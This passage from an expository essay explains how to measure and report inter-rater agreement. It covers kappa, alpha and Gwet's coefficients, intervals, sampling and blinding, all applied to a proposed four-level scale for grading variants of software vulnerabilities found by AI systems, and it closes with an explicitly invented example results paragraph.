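The sample contains so few candidates for level 3 that careful and careless raters could have produced the same ratings, and neither coefficient can correct for that. Distinguishing the two kinds of rater would require more pairs near the boundary. Until a study has those pairs, it should print the table itself, because the empty cell where both raters give level 3 is more informative than any of the coefficients.

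AC1 also depends on how many levels the scale has, including unused ones. If the scale had only levels 2 and 3, G would be 0.1128 and AC1 would be 0.86 instead of 0.88. The difference is small, but adding an unused level to the form shouldn't raise AC1.

AC2 extends AC1 to ordered levels. Gwet replaces P with a weighted agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, and multiplies the sum of the π terms by W / (q(q − 1)) instead of dividing it by q − 1. W is the sum of the credits in all cells of the q × q table, and each cell's credit is 1 minus its penalty. With four levels, linear weights give neighbouring levels a credit of 2/3 and quadratic weights give them 8/9.

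| Coefficient | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Kappa | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.72 | −0.06 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.84 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| AC2, linear weights | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| AC2, quadratic weights | 0.88 | 0.99 |

In the first table, the raters use the levels fairly evenly, and AC1 and AC2 are close to the corresponding kappas. In the second, AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.99, even though the raters never agreed on a level 3 pair. A company could report AC2 to make its rating scheme look better, which is a good reason to choose the coefficient before collecting any ratings.

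### Several raters and missing ratings

Cohen's kappa is for two raters. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) lists several extensions to larger groups, including Fleiss' kappa, which CERT/CC used in its pilot. Fleiss' kappa is based on how often pairs of raters agree on each item, counting every possible pair. In its basic form, it ignores the order of the levels. One can also calculate a weighted kappa for each pair of raters and average the results. Four raters form six pairs, and the separate values would reveal a rater who disagrees with everyone else.

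Alpha needs no extension to handle more than two raters. If four raters give a pair the levels 2, 2, 3 and 2, there are 12 ways to choose one rating and then another from a different rater. Six join a 2 to a 2, three join a 2 to a 3, and three join a 3 to a 2. Krippendorff counts each as 1/3, dividing by one less than the number of ratings, so the pair adds four ratings to the table. A pair with three ratings adds three, and a pair with one rating drops out because there is nothing to compare it with.

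Krippendorff's own example has four observers and 12 items, with seven of the 48 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the five categories are treated as unordered, 0.815 if they are treated as ordered, and 0.849 if they are treated as equally spaced. Unlike alpha, Gwet's AC2 uses items with only one rating to estimate how often raters choose each level, though it leaves them out when calculating agreement.

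These methods can handle missing ratings, but they don't account for why a rating is missing. A rater who falls ill and leaves the last ten pairs ungraded does no harm, but raters who skip the hard pairs can substantially inflate the measured agreement. In the first table, A and B disagreed about levels 2 and 3 on seven pairs. If B had answered "cannot be rated" for those seven, exact agreement on the rest would be 34/43, or 0.79, and ordinal alpha would rise from 0.845 to 0.92.

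A study should therefore not enter "cannot be rated" or "duplicate" as a blank. Plain kappa or the unordered form of alpha could first measure whether raters agree that a pair belongs on the scale at all. A second calculation could then measure agreement on the levels of the pairs that both raters graded. "Unrelated" is easier to include because it can serve as a fifth level, beyond level 4.

### Intervals

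A coefficient from 50 pairs would have been different with another 50. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. Fleiss and colleagues provide formulas for it for both kinds of kappa, correcting earlier formulas that generally gave values that were too large. For the first table, the 95% interval is 0.39 to 0.74 for plain kappa and 0.77 to 0.92 for the quadratic version. The intervals come from the same ratings but don't overlap because the coefficients measure different things. The quadratic interval is much narrower, but this doesn't mean that quadratic weights provide more information about the raters.

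The formulas assume a large sample and produce intervals symmetric around the estimate. Revelle notes in the manual page for the R function *cohen.kappa* that such an interval can extend past 1, the highest value kappa can take.

The bootstrap avoids this. A computer draws 50 pairs at random from the study's 50, returning each one before the next draw, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the coefficient for this new set, repeats the process several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each draw must take a pair together with all its ratings, because drawing ratings separately would destroy the agreement the study is meant to measure. The method works for any of the coefficients here, including alpha.

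It can still fail badly on data like the second table. In that table, the raters never both gave a pair level 3, so no redrawn set can contain such a pair, and without one kappa cannot exceed zero. The interval would therefore end at or below zero and look reassuringly narrow, even though a single shared level 3 in the original ratings would have raised kappa to 0.29.

Redrawing the pairs also treats the raters as fixed, which is fine for measuring how well A and B agree with each other. But a study of a grading scale is usually meant to estimate how well other experts would agree, and they might do better or worse. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the existing formulas had ignored this source of variation. When Gwet later reanalysed Krippendorff's 12 items, the interval for unordered alpha ran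 from 0.42 to 1 if only the items could vary, and from 0.31 to 1 if the four observers could vary as well.

### "Moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect"

Authors often translate coefficients into words. The most popular scheme, from Landis and Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977), labels values up to 0.20 as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, up to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary.

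Under this scheme, agreement in the first table is moderate by plain kappa, substantial by linear kappa and almost perfect by quadratic kappa. An author could therefore get any of the three labels from the same ratings by choosing the weighting. Other schemes use different cutoffs or different words. The kappa of 0.66 for the German code inspectors was "good" under the conventions that El Emam and Wieczorek cited, but Landis and Koch would call it "substantial".

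Labels such as "substantial" also don't reflect how the grades will be used. If a vendor's claim depends on eight flaws being at level 3 instead of level 2, the raters may disagree about all eight even when their overall agreement is "substantial". A much lower coefficient could be enough for a maintainer who only wants to know whether a patch missed something in the same function, provided that the raters rarely disagreed about level 1. In the first table, each rater put ten pairs at level 1, and they agreed on eight.

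## Running and reporting an agreement study

Interpreting any of the coefficients requires assuming that raters worked independently from the same instructions. Readers have to judge from the study's design whether they did, because they can't tell from the coefficients.

The protocol below is a proposal for testing the four-level scale. Much of it comes from medicine, where disagreement between doctors can change a patient's treatment, and especially from the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), which Kottner, Audigé and colleagues published in 2011. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) lists 15 items from the guidelines.

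### The order of the work

1. Write the rubric, including the list of permitted root-cause classes.
2. Pilot it on about 20 pairs, then discard those pairs.
3. Revise the rubric wherever the pilot raters disagreed or misread it. After large changes, run another pilot on new pairs.
4. Freeze the rubric by publishing a dated copy, along with the plan for the analysis.
5. Have the raters grade a new set of pairs, each working alone.
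6. Calculate agreement from those ratings.
7. Adjudicate the disagreements, keeping the original ratings.

A pilot can expose problems with the workload as well as the wording. In the pilot for the survey in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues asked 18 experienced evaluators to score ten vulnerabilities each. Several said they felt depleted, so each person scored only four in the main survey. The researchers also replaced some vulnerabilities and reworded some descriptions that lacked details.

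The textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability* recommends comparing two coders' work, refining the scheme where they differ, and repeating until agreement is adequate. This is a good way to develop a rubric, but agreement in the last round will overstate the rubric's reliability, because the coders have learned each other's habits and stopped when agreement was high. The main study therefore needs new vulnerability pairs and preferably new raters. The list box bug and the five hard cases discussed earlier shaped this rubric, so they can serve as training examples but not as test pairs.

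Raters will probably find faults in the frozen rubric too. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, advises ignoring new categories that coders introduce, except as suggestions for the next version of the instructions. If a rater invents a "level 2.5" halfway through, the organisers should note the idea and ask the rater to choose one of the existing answers.

Besides fixing the choice of coefficient, writing the analysis plan before collecting ratings shows whether those ratings can answer the question. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, describe a student who asked for statistical help only after collecting 2,625 measurements of artery samples. The planned method didn't suit the data, and one of the three raters had used a different technique from the other two, so it was unclear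 whether the raters could be meaningfully compared. As far as Gerke and colleagues know, the student never reported the agreement analysis.

### Why agreement comes before discussion

If two raters discuss every pair before writing down a level, they will agree on nearly everything, perhaps because the rubric is clear or because one rater persuaded the other. Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability* calls kappa meaningless in this situation, because it doesn't show whether a third person, working alone with only the written instructions, would reach the same conclusions.

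In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024) measured agreement before and after discussion. Thirteen breast pathologists classified ten difficult biopsies as showing atypia (abnormal cells that may call for follow-up) or not. Agreement was 64% at first and 77% after two meetings about the same biopsies, although only nine to eleven of the pathologists gave an opinion on each case the second time.

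The paper's summary describes this as a rise in kappa from 0.22 to between 0.6 and 0.8. But the 0.6 for the whole group appears to be Gwet's AC1, which was already 0.33 before the meetings, so the improvement is smaller than it looks in the summary.

Ten of the thirteen pathologists saw atypia in one biopsy at first, but only three of nine saw it on the same slide after the meetings. The discussion may well have led the group to a better answer. But a pathologist who missed the meetings would have only the written criteria, and the 77% doesn't measure how well those work. The discussion also revealed that some pathologists treated a disorderly arrangement of cells as evidence of atypia and others as evidence against it, a fault that better criteria could fix. Testing the revised criteria would require new biopsies.

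Adjudication is still worth doing, because publishing one level per pair requires settling the disagreements. In *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013), three experts diagnosed each biopsy alone, then discussed the cases on which they differed until they agreed. All three had agreed from the start on 180 of the 240 biopsies in the final set.

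A study of pairs should record each time a rater changes a level, and why. The rubric needs revision if the rater changed the level because a colleague interprets "same function" differently, but not if the rater had overlooked a line of code.

### Choosing the pairs

A balanced sample has roughly equal numbers of pairs at each level, so it tests every boundary. A natural sample is a random selection from real findings, such as everything one AI system reported in six months. It represents those findings but may contain only two or three pairs near a boundary that matters.

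The same raters will get different coefficients from the two samples. Suppose two raters each give a pair the correct level 85% of the time and otherwise pick a neighbouring level, choosing each equally often when there are two. They make their mistakes independently.

| Sample | Pairs truly at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Exact agreement | Plain kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 74% | 0.65 |
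| Natural | 5%, 80%, 10%, 5% | 73% | 0.45 |

The raters are equally skilled in both rows, but kappa is lower in the second because they would agree more often by chance. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix explain this in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability of multi-observer ordinal data* (2024) by separating agreement (how close the ratings are) from reliability (how well the ratings distinguish the items). Because kappa depends on the mix of items, they recommend reporting how the items were spread over the levels.

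Exact agreement can also depend heavily on the mix of cases if some levels are harder to grade than others. Oster and colleagues deliberately included extra cases of two diagnoses that pathologists often get wrong. When 115 pathologists each read 60 of the slides, they matched the experts' diagnosis 75% of the time. The figure rises to 92% when the results are weighted to the mix of diagnoses among American women in their fifties.

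If there is enough money, raters should rate both kinds of sample, and the results should be reported separately. To assemble the balanced sample, someone who won't be a rater has to sort candidate pairs into provisional levels, which are used only for selection and not as right answers. The raters shouldn't know how many pairs to expect at each level, or they may adjust their last few answers to fit.

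Both samples need pairs that don't belong on the scale. If every pair is a variant, nobody has to decide where level 4 ends. The unrelated pairs in the balanced sample should include some that could be mistaken for variants, such as two flaws in the same function that belong to different classes. Duplicates are easy to find because several public records often describe the same vulnerability, as in the collection by Dong and colleagues.

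The pairs should also come from many seeds. The artery study's 2,625 measurements came from five blood vessels in three patients, so it had far less independent evidence than 2,625 unrelated measurements would provide. If 60 pairs came from three seeds, one badly worded root-cause sentence could spoil 20 of them. A limit of two pairs per seed would prevent this.

### How many pairs and raters

Vanbelle and colleagues simulated studies to find out how many cases and raters are needed for a 95% interval no wider than 0.20. They assumed a three-level scale, a quadratic kappa of 0.75, and 40%, 40% and 20% of the cases at the three levels. The table gives the percentage of simulated studies that met the 0.20 target.

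| Raters | 30 cases | 40 cases | 50 cases | 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.6 | 94.6 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| 6 | 85.3 | 97.6 | 99.7 | 100 |
| 8 | 89.5 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 |

They chose six raters and 60 cases, which leaves room for some to drop out. They planned for seven raters and 70 cases to show that kappa exceeds 0.70 if its true value is 0.80.

In these simulations, doubling the cases from 30 to 60 helped more than adding three raters. Extra raters are still useful because two colleagues from one company may share habits that other experts don't, and adding cases won't reveal that.

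The figures don't transfer directly to the four-level ladder, which has more levels and suits plain kappa better than quadratic. A rough calculation for exact agreement between two raters needs fewer assumptions:

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / h)²

Here n is the number of pairs, p is the expected agreement, and h is how far the 95% interval may extend on either side of the estimate. If the organisers expect agreement of 0.70 and will accept an interval of 0.10 either way, n = 0.70 × 0.30 × 19.6² = 80.7, or 81 pairs. For 0.05 either way, they would need 323 pairs.

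Some pairs will be impossible to rate. Of the 251 vulnerabilities that Dong and colleagues identified, 232 had public details of how to trigger the flaw. If raters need these details for both flaws in a pair, and the details are missing independently, about 85% of pairs would be usable, so the organisers should start with 95 pairs to end up with 81. They will need more if they want to set aside duplicates and unrelated pairs before calculating agreement on the levels.

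If reading the code for each pair takes 20 minutes, grading 95 pairs would take one person almost 32 hours. The evaluators in the CVSS pilot took about four minutes per vulnerability, but they worked from a short description. With six raters, the organisers could assign each pair to three of them at random, which halves each rater's load. Krippendorff's alpha can still be calculated with the missing ratings. Having each rater grade 15 or 20 pairs again a month later would show how consistent they are.

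### What the raters know

Each rater should get the same evidence packet for a pair: the seed's patch, the relevant revisions of the code, a plain description of each flaw and the root-cause sentence. Oster and colleagues similarly cut new slides from the stored tissue so that staining and image quality would be consistent. The packet shouldn't indicate which function each missing check belongs in.

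Because the raters share a root-cause sentence for each seed, the study will test whether they apply it in the same way, but not whether two people would write the same one. To test that as well, a second writer could produce sentences for 20 of the seeds without seeing the first set, and another group of raters could use them to grade the pairs from those seeds. If the levels differ much more between the groups than within them, the wording is probably the cause.

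The packet should also hide who or what found the new flaw. A rater who distrusts AI companies might see a closer resemblance when an AI system found the flaw, and an enthusiast might see a more distant one. FreeBSD's advisory credits Claude by name, so the organisers would have to rewrite the description and remove such credits from commit messages. Some raters will recognise famous flaws anyway. After each pair, all raters could say whether they recognised it and guess whether a person or an AI system found the new flaw. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the hiding didn't work, and the study should also report its results without the recognised pairs.

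Raters' knowledge of the code is harder to equalise. One evaluator in the CVSS pilot was unsure what privileges an attack required because they did not know the application framework. Raters should therefore record how well they know each codebase in a pair. The choice of raters depends on who will use the scale. Gerke and colleagues distinguish studies of particular raters, who do the job every day, from studies whose raters represent a wider group. Researchers should test a rubric for PDFium's own triage team on that team, but they need outsiders to test a rubric for checking companies' public claims.

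Nobody should rate a flaw that they found or fixed, or that their employer's AI system found. The people who wrote the rubric shouldn't rate either, because they know what they meant it to say. Maintainers know the code best, but a missed level 1 variant may embarrass them. One compromise is to let maintainers answer factual questions, such as what a return value means, and send each answer to every rater.

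Even with these precautions, people may behave differently in a test. Oster and colleagues warn that clinicians may give the answer they think is expected, and say it would be better to mix test cases into ordinary practice. A triage team could do the same by adding old pairs to its normal queue, if its members agreed in advance to take part.

Some pairs involve a flaw that has no patch yet. Sending the details to six raters increases the risk of a leak, but leaving such pairs out biases the sample towards projects that fix flaws quickly. The safest course is to wait for the patch. If the study can't wait and the maintainers consent, raters could work under a confidentiality agreement, and the organisers would publish the levels straight away and the evidence later. Dong and colleagues similarly masked most of the advisory number for the flaw in ms-swift. The organisers could also publish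 a cryptographic hash of each withheld packet, which would let readers check later that nobody had altered the file.

### When matching totals hide disagreement

Suppose a company wants to announce how many of its AI system's 50 findings lie at level 3 or beyond, using the ratings in the first invented table. Rater A puts 25 pairs there and rater B puts 24. The totals are close, but the raters disagree about whether seven of the pairs belong there. A includes four of them and B includes the other three.

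| Line | A's pairs beyond it | B's pairs beyond it | Beyond it for both | On different sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between levels 1 and 2 | 40 | 40 | 38 | 4 |
| Between levels 2 and 3 | 25 | 24 | 21 | 7 |
| Between levels 3 and 4 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The company could defend a count of 21 if both raters have to agree, or 28 if one is enough, and it should report both. The seven disagreements make up 14% of the sample, but with only 50 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 26%.

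Two matching totals can also both be far too high. Suppose a system finds 90 close variants and 10 distant ones, and each rater misclassifies 10% of each group. On average, each rater will label nine distant variants and nine close ones as distant, for a total of 18, nearly twice the true number. But if the raters' errors are independent, they will disagree on about 18 of the 100 variants, and a reader who sees that figure will know to distrust the total.

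### What to report

The GRRAS items fit a study of pairs with little change.

| GRRAS items | What a study of pairs would report |
|---|---|
| Title or abstract (1) | That the study measured agreement, between raters or over time |
| The measuring device (2) | The full rubric, its version and the date of freezing |
| Subjects and sampling (3, 7) | Where the pairs came from, how the organisers chose them, and which they left out |
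| Raters (4, 12) | Experience, knowledge of each codebase and conflicts of interest |
| Earlier evidence (5) | Any previous tests of the rubric, including the pilot |
| Numbers (6, 11) | Planned and actual pairs, seeds, raters and repeat ratings, with reasons for the plan |
| Rating process and independence (8, 9) | The evidence packet, what it hid, and any contact between raters |
| Statistics (10, 13) | Each coefficient with its weights, its interval and the method for the interval |
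| Practical relevance (14) | How far disagreement could change the published counts |
| Detailed results (15) | Every rater's answer to every question for each pair |

Under the items on statistics, Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting at least one coefficient that corrects for chance and one that doesn't. The method used to calculate the interval also matters. *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm* reports a kappa of 0.61 for three pathologists who judged 199 tumour samples, with a 95% interval from 0.612 to 0.616, which is too narrow to be plausible for 199 cases.

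The same paper does report agreement separately around each cutoff, as every study of an ordered scale should. Any two of the pathologists agreed on 74% of cases around the lower cutoff and 77% around the upper one. For the four-level scale, the equivalent is to report the last column of the table of lines above, alongside the full table of ratings.

GRRAS is a guideline for reporting, so a badly designed study can comply with every item. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a protocol for reviewing medical studies, adapts it into a quality check that covers how each study handled missing or indeterminate ratings. A study of pairs should likewise report how many pairs each rater called unratable and what evidence was missing. Oster and colleagues also suggest adding descriptions of the database that supplied the cases and the method for settling the reference answer.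 For pairs, describing that method means listing every level that adjudication changed.

A results paragraph could look like this. The study and all its numbers are invented, and the 50 graded pairs are those in the first table.

> Two security researchers independently assessed 70 pairs from 48 seeds, using version 1.2 of the rubric. Neither had helped to write the rubric or worked on the codebases. Both assigned one of the four levels to 50 pairs. They agreed that ten others were unrelated and six were duplicates, and at least one rater found the remaining four unratable because the seed's patch was missing. For the 50 graded pairs, exact agreement was 68% (95% interval 54% to 79%, Wilson method) and unweighted kappa was 0.57 (0.39 to 0.74, large-sample formula). The raters split between levels 1 and 2 on four pairs, between levels 2 and 3 on seven, and between levels 3 and 4 on five. Rater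 A placed 25 pairs at level 3 or 4 and rater B placed 24, with 21 in common. Adjudication settled all 16 disagreements, nine at A's level and seven at B's, and left 23 pairs at level 3 or 4. We publish the rubric, the evidence packets and both sets of original ratings.
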